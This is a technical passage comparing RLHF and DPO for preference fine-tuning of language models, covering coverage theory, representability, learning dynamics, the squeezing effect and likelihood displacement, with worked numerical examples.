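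RLHF and DPO still differ because RLHF applies the KL penalty to responses that the policy generates. If y₃ starts with a probability of 0.0001, the policy that gives it a probability of 0.9 has a KL divergence of 8.0 from the reference model, compared with 0.69 for a policy that always answers y₁. Only a mistakenly high reward for y₃ could offset this larger penalty. In DPO, β acts only on responses in the dataset, so DPO doesn't penalize moving probability to y₃.

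Xu and colleagues also tested this on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using small neural networks and a dataset that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but the policy trained with PPO gave them low probability and learned the optimal answers. This supports the explanation based on the KL penalty, but a problem with only 64 prompt-response combinations is weak evidence of how large the effect is in a language model.

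*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) generalizes this contrast in a theorem about coverage. Global coverage is necessary and sufficient for offline methods such as DPO to converge to the optimal policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, a weaker condition. The paper proposes a hybrid that keeps DPO's loss on the preference pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses from the policy, which fixes the problem in the example.

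DPO can also gain coverage by training on responses sampled from its own policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of collecting n labels. An offline learner collects them all on responses from the starting model. An on-policy learner divides them across rounds, and in each round it samples responses from the latest policy, obtains labels and minimises the DPO loss again. The paper measures coverage by a number C, which is large when the sampled responses carry little information about the target policy. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with the distance between the starting model and the target.

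For offline learning, they prove that in the worst case no method's error can shrink faster than in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of labels, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C/ε² labels. For on-policy DPO, once each round has enough labels, the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and the total number of labels needed is on the order of C × ln(1/ε). If ε is 0.01, ignoring constants, offline learning needs 10,000C labels and on-policy DPO needs 4.6C. On-policy DPO does better because each improved policy generates responses whose labels are more informative about the target.

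These bounds assume Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy built from a fixed set of known features, a target that such a policy can represent, and a judge whose labels follow people's true preferences. An AI judge's labels may not follow those preferences, and Kim, Yun and colleagues acknowledge that repeated training on one AI judge's labels can lead to overfitting. They also keep the original reference model in every round, which keeps the target fixed, whereas some online versions of DPO change the target by replacing the reference model after each round.

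Some offline methods can handle poor coverage without generating new responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes methods whose guarantees depend only on how well the data cover one good policy, whereas plain DPO needs data that cover every policy the model could represent. Two earlier methods achieve this by adding a chi-squared penalty or a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO. The paper's own method, PEPO, does so without a reward model or assumptions about where the responses came from, though the proof covers only models with a separate parameter for each response.

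### When a model cannot represent the optimum

Shi and colleagues keep the unlimited data and drop the assumption that the models are flexible enough. They compare the final policies by their score on the RLHF objective, using the true reward:

| | Reward model can represent r | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent π* | Both reach π* | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either may be better |

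If the policy is too limited but the reward model is not, RLHF learns the exact reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO finds the policy that best predicts the labels, which may be a different one. For example, suppose a policy chooses between a long and a short answer on three prompts, but must give the long answer the same probability on all three. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The long answer's reward is 6 higher than the short answer's on the first prompt and 2 lower on the other two.

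With β = 1, RLHF averages the three gaps. The average favours the long answer by 0.67, so RLHF gives that answer a probability of 0.66. DPO matches the average share of votes instead. The long answer wins 99.8% of comparisons on the first prompt and 11.9% on each of the others, an average of 41%, so DPO gives it a probability of 0.41. The methods favour opposite answers because a share of votes can't exceed 100%, however large the reward gap. A gap of 6 counts three times as much as a gap of 2 in the average reward, but it moves the vote share only slightly further from one half.

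Shi and colleagues prove that a gap between RLHF and DPO can remain even when online DPO trains on fresh data sampled with PILAF, a method designed to make the online DPO loss approximate the RLHF objective.

If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage because it can reach π* directly from the labels, while RLHF optimises a distorted reward. This case is plausible, since OpenAI's InstructGPT pipeline paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of up to 175 billion. If both models are too limited, RLHF and DPO end with equal scores provided that each available reward function corresponds to exactly one available policy. Online DPO can outperform both in that case.

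Shi and colleagues also find a difference when both models are flexible enough but the data are finite. In their example, the reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model that exploits this has an error on the order of k ln(d)/n after n labels, whereas DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the numerators are about 92 and 10,000. DPO lacks this advantage because it expresses the reward through the policy's probabilities, which distorts the reward's simple structure. The comparison relies on a linear model and on a reward model built to look for few features, so it shows that such a gap is possible but doesn't establish that it is typical.

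### The dispute over ranking

Yang and colleagues propose a further condition. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if π* makes the preferred response more likely than the dispreferred one in every pair. The worked example can test this, because π* puts the preferred response ahead of the dispreferred one at β = 1 but behind it at β = 2. The one-pair proof gives the following margins:

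| | β = 1 (condition holds) | β = 2 (condition fails) |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum for the true reward | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| DPO, labels split 88% to 12% | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| DPO, a single label | No finite minimum | No finite minimum |

The condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for DPO and RLHF to end at the same model. When the labels are in their true proportions, DPO reaches the RLHF optimum in both columns, even though the condition fails in the column where that optimum ranks the responses in the wrong order. With a single label, DPO misses the optimum in both columns, including the one where the condition holds.

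The proof's error is that it treats the labels differently in its two halves. To show that the condition is sufficient, Yang and colleagues argue that π* predicts the true share of people who prefer each response and therefore minimises the loss. This is correct only if both labels are present in their true proportions. To show that the condition is necessary, they widen the margin of π* slightly and calculate that the loss falls, but they count only the labels that favour the preferred response. The result would be the same if the condition held, so it can't show that the condition is necessary.

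Including the other 12% of labels reverses the result. If the implied reward gap rises from its optimal value of 2 to 3, the labels that favor the preferred response lower the average loss by 0.069, but the labels that favor the dispreferred response raise it by 0.110. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response π* ranks first. They still maintain that the objectives differ, because the DPO loss always falls as the gap grows. This is true for a single label, but the loss averaged over both kinds of label rises once the gap exceeds its optimal value.

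Real datasets usually lie between these cases. Each pair has one label, but a model that generalises across similar pairs effectively averages their labels. The more closely a model fits individual labels, the further it moves from the RLHF optimum, regardless of how π* ranks the responses.

Part of the argument is correct. A policy can have a lower DPO loss than the reference model and still make the dispreferred response more likely than the preferred one, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the policy ranks the two correctly. Yang and colleagues call the set of these policies the "undesirable solution space". With exact training, however, DPO ends in this space only when RLHF does, provided the labels appear in their true proportions. If there is only a single label, the margin keeps growing and the policy eventually leaves the space.

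Their argument about how long this takes is stronger. The strength of a DPO update is proportional to σ(−h), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the implied gap grows. On a public dataset with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model, they found that the reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.7. If a pair starts with a margin of −46.7 and β = 0.1, the factor falls to 0.009, about 2% of its initial value, by the time the two responses are equally likely. A training run of ordinary length may well stop before then.

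They also report that 45.5% of pairs in this dataset violate their condition at β = 0.1. This figure depends on the scale of the reward, and their average reward gap divided by β is only 0.20, which makes the average gap 0.02. If these were Bradley-Terry rewards, people would choose the preferred response in a pair with that gap just 50.5% of the time. A gap of 2 would move the margin by 20 and change the ranking in many more pairs. The measurement shows that the reference model often strongly favours the dispreferred response, but not that DPO and RLHF have different optima for those pairs.

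As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a term to the RLHF objective that pushes the preferred response above the dispreferred one. They derive a DPO-style loss from this modified objective. This may be desirable if a developer cares about the ranking itself. But when the ordinary RLHF optimum ranks the dispreferred response first, a method that guarantees the opposite order must end at a different model.

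## What one training step does to the probabilities

Many policies can minimise the DPO loss, so the policy that a training run reaches depends on the steps it takes. Each step uses a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises some quantity fastest. RLHF and DPO both make a dispreferred response less likely by moving the parameters against the gradient of its log-probability. They differ in which responses they make less likely, how strongly they do so and when they stop.

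### The policy-gradient update

RLHF maximises the average reward of responses that the policy generates itself. Policy-gradient methods do this with an identity. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of ln π(y), so:

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ ln π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, and a training program can estimate it by generating some. The program can also subtract a constant b, the baseline, from every reward. This doesn't change the average, because the probabilities always add up to one and the average of ∇ ln π(y) is therefore zero. Each sampled response then contributes this step, where η is the learning rate:

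change in parameters = η × (r(y) − b) × ∇ ln π(y)

The difference between a response's reward and the baseline, r(y) − b, is called the advantage. A training step pushes down the probability of a response whose reward is below the baseline, and the response's contribution to the update doubles if the gap doubles. The same mediocre response can become more likely in one batch and less likely in another because the baseline differs between them.

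PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) describes the GRPO update for questions with checkable answers, where a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58 if two responses are correct and −1.73 if six are. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't lower the probability of any of them.

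### Clipping and the KL penalty

Generating responses is slow, so PPO takes several steps on each batch. It tracks how far the policy has moved with a ratio ρ for each token, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the response was generated. PPO then maximises the smaller of two products: the advantage times ρ, and the advantage times clipped ρ, which stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

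Suppose the advantage is −1 and ε is 0.2. At ρ = 0.9, the unclipped and clipped terms both equal −0.9, and lowering ρ still improves the objective. At ρ = 0.7, they are −0.7 and −0.8. PPO uses the smaller term, −0.8, which no longer depends on ρ, so it stops pushing a token down once the token has lost 20% of its probability. GRPO clips in the same way.

Clipping limits how much a token's probability changes per batch, but it doesn't limit the total change, because each new batch comes from a newer policy and the ratio starts again at 1. A token that loses 20% of its probability in each batch keeps about 11% of it after ten batches and about 0.001% after 50. Clipping also stops only the token's own term in the loss from pushing its probability down further, so updates to other tokens can still lower it.

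The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model over a whole run by adjusting the reward of every response the policy generates. With β = 0.1, the reward falls by 1 for a response that has become 10 nats (units of natural log-probability) more likely than under the reference model, and rises by 1 for a response that has become 10 nats less likely. At the RLHF optimum, all adjusted rewards are equal, so using their common value as the baseline makes every advantage zero, and training stops changing the probabilities.

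Some reinforcement learning runs lack this restraint. For example, the GRPO loss that Ren analyses has no KL term, and its ratio compares the current model with the one that generated the responses, not with a frozen SFT model.

### The DPO update

Let m be the growth of the margin since the start of training, meaning the policy's margin minus the reference model's. The DPO loss for one pair is −ln σ(βm), and its slope with respect to m is −β σ(−βm). The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so the gradient of m involves only the policy. Moving the parameters to reduce the loss gives:

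change in parameters = η × β σ(−βm) × [∇ ln π(y_w) − ∇ ln π(y_l)]

A DPO step is the same as a policy-gradient step in which the policy generated both responses, with an advantage of β σ(−βm) for the preferred response and −β σ(−βm) for the dispreferred one. DPO applies this step even if the policy would almost never generate either response.

The factor σ(−βm) is the logistic weight of the pair. With β = 0.1 it takes these values:

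| Growth of the margin, in nats | −20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic weight | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

DPO's weight shrinks slowly. At 20 nats, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's has grown by a factor of about 500 million, but the weight is still nearly a quarter of its initial value.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) explains how β restrains the update. A larger β lowers the logistic weight of pairs that the policy already separates better than the reference model does, and raises it for pairs that the policy separates worse. β also multiplies the step. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore makes the first step five times larger, but once the margin has grown by 20 nats, the step is about 500 times smaller than it would be at 0.1.

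The reference model appears in the update only through the margin m. It sets the zero point from which DPO measures m, but it doesn't limit how far either response's probability can fall. If both log-probabilities fall by 100 nats, m and the weight stay the same.

Every pair also starts with a weight of 0.5, whether its dispreferred response has a log-probability of −40 or −400. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, argues that this contributes to instability. The logistic weight often fails to suppress the large, noisy gradients from "easy negatives", dispreferred responses to which the model already assigns low probability.

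### One step with four outputs

A small example shows why lowering the probability of an already unlikely output can do damage. Suppose a model chooses among four outputs. The most likely output has a probability of 0.90, the preferred output 0.07, the dispreferred output 0.01, and the remaining output 0.02.

For a step of size 1, moving against the gradient of an output's log-probability lowers that output's softmax score by one minus its probability. It also raises every other score by that output's own probability. Moving along the gradient does the reverse. The results are:

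| Step | Leader | Preferred | Bystander | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Push the dispreferred output down | 0.957 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Push the preferred output up | 0.639 | 0.310 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Do both at once | 0.808 | 0.171 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| Push the leader down | 0.885 | 0.082 | 0.022 | 0.011 |

In the second row, the dispreferred output falls as intended, but the preferred output and the bystander each lose more than half their probability. The leader gains 0.057, of which only 0.008 comes from the dispreferred output and the rest from the other two.

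An output's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A gradient step lowers the dispreferred output's probability by shrinking the numerator and enlarging the denominator. Raising the score of the most probable output enlarges the denominator most. Here that score rises by 0.90, which multiplies its exponential by 2.46, and the denominator grows by a factor of 2.31. The preferred output's exponential grows by a factor of only 1.07, so its probability falls too.

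The unlikelihood penalty that Welleck and colleagues used against repetition would have had much less effect here. It lowers an unwanted output's score in proportion to that output's probability, so the push would be 0.01. DPO's push is largest for the least probable outputs, and here it is 0.99 before the logistic weight is applied.

When the two pushes happen together, their side effects cancel. Pushing the preferred output up also lowers each output's score by its own probability, and pushing the dispreferred output down also raises each score by the same amount. As a result, the preferred output's score rises by 1 and the dispreferred output's score falls by 1. The preferred output's probability more than doubles, and the leader and the bystander keep their relative proportions.

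A policy gradient affects the probabilities differently because it trains on outputs sampled from the policy. If the preferred output gets a reward of 1, the dispreferred output −1 and the others 0, the average reward is 0.06. One step, averaged over everything the policy might generate, changes the probabilities to 0.891 for the leader, 0.078 for the preferred output, 0.021 for the remaining outputs and 0.0103 for the dispreferred output, which has become slightly more likely. The leader's reward is only a little below average, but the policy generates it 90 times as often as the dispreferred output, so it receives most of the downward push. The probability it loses is spread over all the other outputs, including the dispreferred one. The dispreferred output starts to become less likely once the preferred output is about as likely as the leader.

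### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call the movement in the second row the squeezing effect. They analyse a softmax on top of fixed features, where training changes only the last layer. They prove that a single downward push of any size lowers the target's probability and raises the probability of the most likely of the other outputs, because that output's score rises by more than any other.

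The effects on the remaining outputs are described as trends, without a guarantee. For small steps, the algebra gives a rule: another output gains probability if its probability plus that of the dispreferred output exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, and loses probability if it falls short. In the example, the squares add up to 0.815. The most likely output and the dispreferred output have a combined probability of 0.91, so the most likely output gains. The preferred and dispreferred outputs have a combined probability of only 0.08, so the preferred output loses.

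The rule accounts for their trends. More outputs lose probability when the distribution is more peaked, because the sum of squares is larger, and when the target is less likely, because it contributes less to the comparison. If the target is the most likely output, as in the last row of the table, its probability of 0.90 alone exceeds the sum of squares, 0.815, so every other output gains probability.

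Ren and Sutherland illustrated this with a softmax over 50 classes and a learning rate of 0.5. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, pushing one down spread its lost probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution concentrated on classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely class, moved its lost probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 10⁻⁵, raised class 11 sharply and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was stronger with 1,000 classes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces these cases and attributes the effect to the softmax rather than to any feature of language models.

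This suggests why the source of the training responses matters. Off-policy dispreferred responses often have little probability under the policy, and pushing down unlikely responses causes the most squeezing. On-policy responses tend to be more probable. Ren and Sutherland add that PPO's loss automatically avoids large downward pushes on unlikely outputs. The ratio ρ can't fully explain this, because it compares a token's probability with its value at sampling, so it starts at 1 even for a rare token. The protection comes mostly from sampling, since a policy seldom generates outputs to which it assigns low probability. But an ordinary response still contains some unlikely tokens, so on-policy training reduces squeezing without ruling it out.

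*SPS* (2026) extends the argument to whole responses in reinforcement learning and states that penalising low-probability sequences sharpens the model's distribution. Its derivation lowers the log-probability of one sequence and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. But this multiplies the probability of every other sequence by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. If whole responses are squeezed, the cause must be the tokens and parameters they share.

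### Why the side effects need not cancel

Each DPO update pushes the preferred response's probability up and the dispreferred response's down, and in the four-output example both moved as intended. But that example has only one context. In a language model, once the two responses diverge, their later tokens are predicted from different preceding text.

Ren uses the example of a preferred response that begins "I think" and a dispreferred one that begins "I don't believe". At each of the first two tokens, the preceding text is the same in both responses, so the upward and downward pushes act on the same distribution and their side effects cancel. From the third token on, the contexts differ, and the side effects of each push fall on a distribution that the other affects only indirectly.

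How much of a push carries over from one context to another depends on the network. Ren and Sutherland split the effect of a single training step into three factors. Write x_u for the context that the step trains on and x_o for a context where someone observes the result:

change in ln π(· | x_o) ≈ −η × A(x_o) × K(x_o, x_u) × G(x_u)

- G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores at x_u. In supervised fine-tuning it is the model's probabilities minus the correct answer, which counts as 1 for the right token and 0 for the others.
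- K measures how far a change at x_u carries over to x_o. It comes from multiplying the gradients of the scores in the two contexts, and it is large when the same parameters affect both in the same way.
- A turns changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, so that the probabilities still add up to one.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, training a small network on an image of a 4 also raised the probability it gave to "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike, which makes K large. The training hardly changed its predictions for images of dissimilar digits.

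DPO has two such products, one for each response. Each has its own K, and the second product has the opposite sign. If the contexts are identical, the two K factors are equal and the side effects cancel exactly; otherwise, some of the side effects remain.

In the four-output example, suppose that the downward push is applied at full strength but the upward push, which comes from a different context, is applied at only quarter strength. The probabilities become 0.937, 0.050, 0.011 and 0.002. The preferred output falls from 0.070 to 0.050 even though part of the step raises it, while its margin over the dispreferred output grows from 1.9 to 3.2 nats. This effect is called likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues attribute it to similarity between the two responses' internal representations rather than to an imbalance like this one.

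A real dataset has thousands of pairs, and Ren argues that their side effects accumulate unevenly. Upward pushes spread probability out by raising many different plausible continuations. Downward pushes also have various targets, but each one adds probability to whichever token is already most likely. To test this, Ren trained a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, in which each token's probability depends only on the token before it. The preferred and dispreferred sequences were random and of equal length. The distributions became flatter with upward pushes alone and noticeably more peaked with both kinds at equal strength.

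The result agrees with the argument, but it may have a simpler explanation. Repeatedly raising the probability of some tokens and lowering that of others makes the distribution more peaked, even when the side effects cancel perfectly. In the four-output example, ten paired steps would give the preferred output more than 99.9% of the probability. So a more peaked distribution doesn't by itself show that squeezing took place. We would also need to see probability moving to tokens that no preferred response favours.

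### Evidence from trained models

Ren and Sutherland looked for that movement in language models. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion, on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also prepared responses that were not in the training data, including rephrasings of both responses in the pair, unrelated English sentences and shuffled words. They recorded how the log-probability of each kind of response changed during training.

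During supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, their average log-probability rose from about −130 to −90. The log-probabilities of the dispreferred responses and the rephrasings also rose at first, but later fell. This fits the decomposition, in which training on one response also raises the probability of similar ones while the push is strong. Once the push weakens, the requirement that probabilities add up to one has the larger effect and lowers them.

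DPO produced a different pattern, in which all the tracked responses, including the preferred ones, were losing probability after the first few updates. The margin still grew throughout, and rephrasings of preferred responses fell more slowly than rephrasings of dispreferred ones, as one would expect if pushes carry over to similar text.

To find where the probability went, they fed each preferred response through the model and recorded the log-probability of the most likely token at every position. The sum of these rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the training data), faster than the log-probability of the preferred responses had risen during supervised fine-tuning. Ren reports a similar rise when the preceding text was random words.

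This is direct evidence that DPO made the models' predictions more peaked and took probability away from the tokens in the preferred responses. It doesn't show what the models would write, because the most likely tokens at successive positions need not form a sentence. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharpening could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training. They show examples but don't measure how often the repetition happens.

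They also varied how long they trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone before DPO. Longer fine-tuning makes the model's output distribution more peaked and the dispreferred responses less likely. After ten epochs, the log-probabilities of all the tracked responses fell faster under DPO than after one epoch, as the squeezing account predicts.

Their strongest test changes the cause directly. If the damage comes from pushing down responses that are already unlikely, making those responses more likely beforehand should reduce it. They therefore fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses, and then ran DPO as usual. The other responses fell more slowly, and the probability of the most likely tokens dropped at the start of DPO and ended below its level in the ordinary pipeline. Two AI judges compared the resulting models on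 1,000 test prompts:

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate of the altered pipeline, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the altered model was slightly worse, as expected after training on worse responses. After DPO, both judges rated it better, though they disagreed widely about how much. The comparison supports the idea that unlikely targets do harm, but the extra fine-tuning also gave the model twice as many responses to learn from, which may account for some of the gain. Ren warns against using the method when dispreferred responses contain inappropriate material, since the first stage teaches the model to produce it.

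These models are small and date from 2023 and early 2024. Ren and Sutherland say that their framework doesn't apply directly to PPO. Ren later extended it to GRPO and described a milder effect related to displacement, in which the probability of a correct response barely rises after an update, or even falls. Ren's thesis traces this to particular tokens in the wrong responses, and reports that weakening the penalty on those tokens largely removed the problem. So sampling from the current policy doesn't by itself prevent the penalty on one response from lowering another's probability or limiting its rise.

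### Squeezing as a matter of curvature

The analysis so far shows which outputs gain or lose probability, but not how quickly. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same simplified model to work out the speed for all outputs at once. (Logits are the scores that enter the softmax.) They track the residual, the model's probabilities minus the label, and split it into directions by the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes along each direction.

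For a small step of size s, the part of the residual along a direction with curvature λ changes by these factors:

- Upward push: 1 − sλ
- Downward push: 1 + sλ

Ordinary training therefore shrinks the residual and a downward push enlarges it, in both cases fastest in the directions with high curvature. In the four-output example, the three curvatures are about 0.14, 0.03 and 0.01. Under a downward push, the residual grows fastest in the 0.14 direction, which moves probability to the leader, mainly from the preferred output.

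Luo and colleagues reproduced the effect with three classes. They trained a model on class 0, then trained it to lower the probability of class 1. The probabilities of classes 1 and 2 both fell, and only that of class 0 rose.

Their remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a slightly shifted copy of the parameters to favour regions of low curvature. They shift only the output layer, which adds 2–3% to training time. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B on preference data, the method made preferred responses more probable than ordinary DPO did and stopped the most confident responses from becoming more probable. It also slowed the fall in the probability of dispreferred responses.

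The gains in quality were modest. With Pythia-2.8B on a dialogue dataset, the win rate against the SFT model rose from 70.5% to 72.3%, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. That was with the best shift size, and a shift ten times larger or smaller brought the win rate below plain DPO's. On a test of refusing harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT refused 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with the shift. All the reported test rates are multiples of 1/65, which suggests a test set of about 65 prompts. If so, the last two figures differ by three prompts.

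## Log-probabilities measured during training

To see what DPO does over a whole run, researchers feed both responses of each training pair through the model at intervals and record their log-probabilities. In many runs both fall while the margin between them grows. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a recent example, in which GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of dialogue preferences:

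| Epoch | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The margin grew by 117 nats because the log-probability of the dispreferred responses fell by 178 nats and that of the preferred ones fell by only 61. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is an unusually long run, but Ren and Sutherland saw the log-probabilities of both responses falling after the first few updates. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports the same pattern in Pythia-410M, where the log-probability fell most for text that was already improbable.

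### The first explanations

The first reports date from 2024, and their explanations differ. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues blamed pairs with a small edit distance, where a few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one response into the other. Tajwar and colleagues, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, also suspected similar responses, along with limited model capacity and a large number of training pairs. Rafailov and colleagues, in *From r to Q\**, pointed to the supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

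There is a mathematical argument for suspecting the fine-tuning stage. Developers often fine-tune the model on the preferred responses first, so the reference model imitates them. If it did so perfectly, the preferred responses would be ordinary samples from the reference model. The average change in the log-probability of such samples is:

Σ π_ref(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and falls as soon as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites a similar argument that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely.

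The argument applies only if the preferred responses are typical of the reference model, so "inevitably" is too strong. In the earlier example with three responses, the RLHF optimum at β = 1 lowers the average log-probability by 0.11 nats but raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 1.04 nats.

### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues measure likelihood displacement across a dataset by how much the average log-probability of its preferred responses falls between the start and end of training. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

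Other papers use the term differently. *ACPO* (2026) applies it to a DPO run on a model that processes images and text. The implicit reward of the preferred responses, β ln[π/π_ref], rose at first and then declined to about +2. Since it was still positive, these responses remained more likely than under the reference model, so this run doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition. Pipano and colleagues cite eleven papers for the claim that DPO tends to reduce the probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses to zero, which is much stronger than saying that they fall.

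To test the explanations from 2024, Razin and colleagues removed most of the suspected causes at once. They used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model whether it agrees, with a one-token answer. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

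| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Gained, same meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
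| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because "yes" and "Yes" mean the same thing. Displacement was catastrophic when the two answers in the pair were similar in meaning. For example, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

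A model with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity for one pair, so displacement requires neither limited capacity nor a large dataset. It also occurred in models trained without SFT, and with IPO instead of DPO. These factors may still make it worse. Razin and colleagues prove that additional pairs can further lower the probability of a preferred response, for example when the same response is the dispreferred answer to another prompt.

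### Why similar answers displace each other

Their explanation starts with how a model scores tokens. At each position in a text, the network produces a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h, that represents the text so far. Every token z in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding W_z. The token's score is the inner product W_z · h, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

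With one-token answers, the softmax's divisor cancels out of the margin:

ln π(y_w) − ln π(y_l) = (W_w − W_l) · h

A training step therefore increases the margin by moving h in the direction W_w − W_l. This changes the score of every token z in proportion to W_z · (W_w − W_l), even if z appears in neither answer.

An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how "Yes" can gain. The first number represents agreement, and the second represents some other property that "Yes" and "No" share. Suppose that a step of size 1 changes only h:

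| | No (preferred) | Never (dispreferred) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | (−1, 1) | (−1.5, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Change in score | +0.5 | −0.75 | +1.5 |
| Probability before | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability after | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

"No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes most of what they have in common. The remaining direction, (0.5, 1), points more toward "Yes" than toward "No". The margin between "No" and "Never" therefore grows by 1.25 nats even though "No" loses a tenth of its probability.

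Real training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes up the preferred token's probability. If only the unembeddings changed, the side effects of pushing the preferred token up and the dispreferred token down would cancel, as in the earlier example with four outputs, and the preferred token could never lose probability. Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect in this setting, where the embeddings are fixed, so Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. They are right about one-token answers, but in longer responses the upward and downward pushes act on different contexts and needn't cancel, so squeezing may still contribute.

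### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues prove that the hidden embeddings at all positions matter. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and let H_l be the same sum for the dispreferred response. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The first term estimates how much lowering the probability of the dispreferred response also lowers that of the preferred one. The second term, the squared length of H_w, estimates how much raising the probability of each token in the preferred response also raises that of its other tokens. A high score therefore predicts that the preferred response will become less likely.

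The exact theorem gives each pair of positions a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. Most coefficients were positive in the models and datasets examined, so the score sets them all to one. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training.

The score depends heavily on response length. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, a preferred response of 10 tokens and a dispreferred one of 15 would have a score of 10 × 15 − 10² = 50. Swapping the two lengths would give −75. Real embeddings also tend to point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset, over 99% of the inner products between the two responses' embeddings were positive. A length-normalised version of the score divides the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square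 of the preferred response's length, which gives zero for both orderings in the example.

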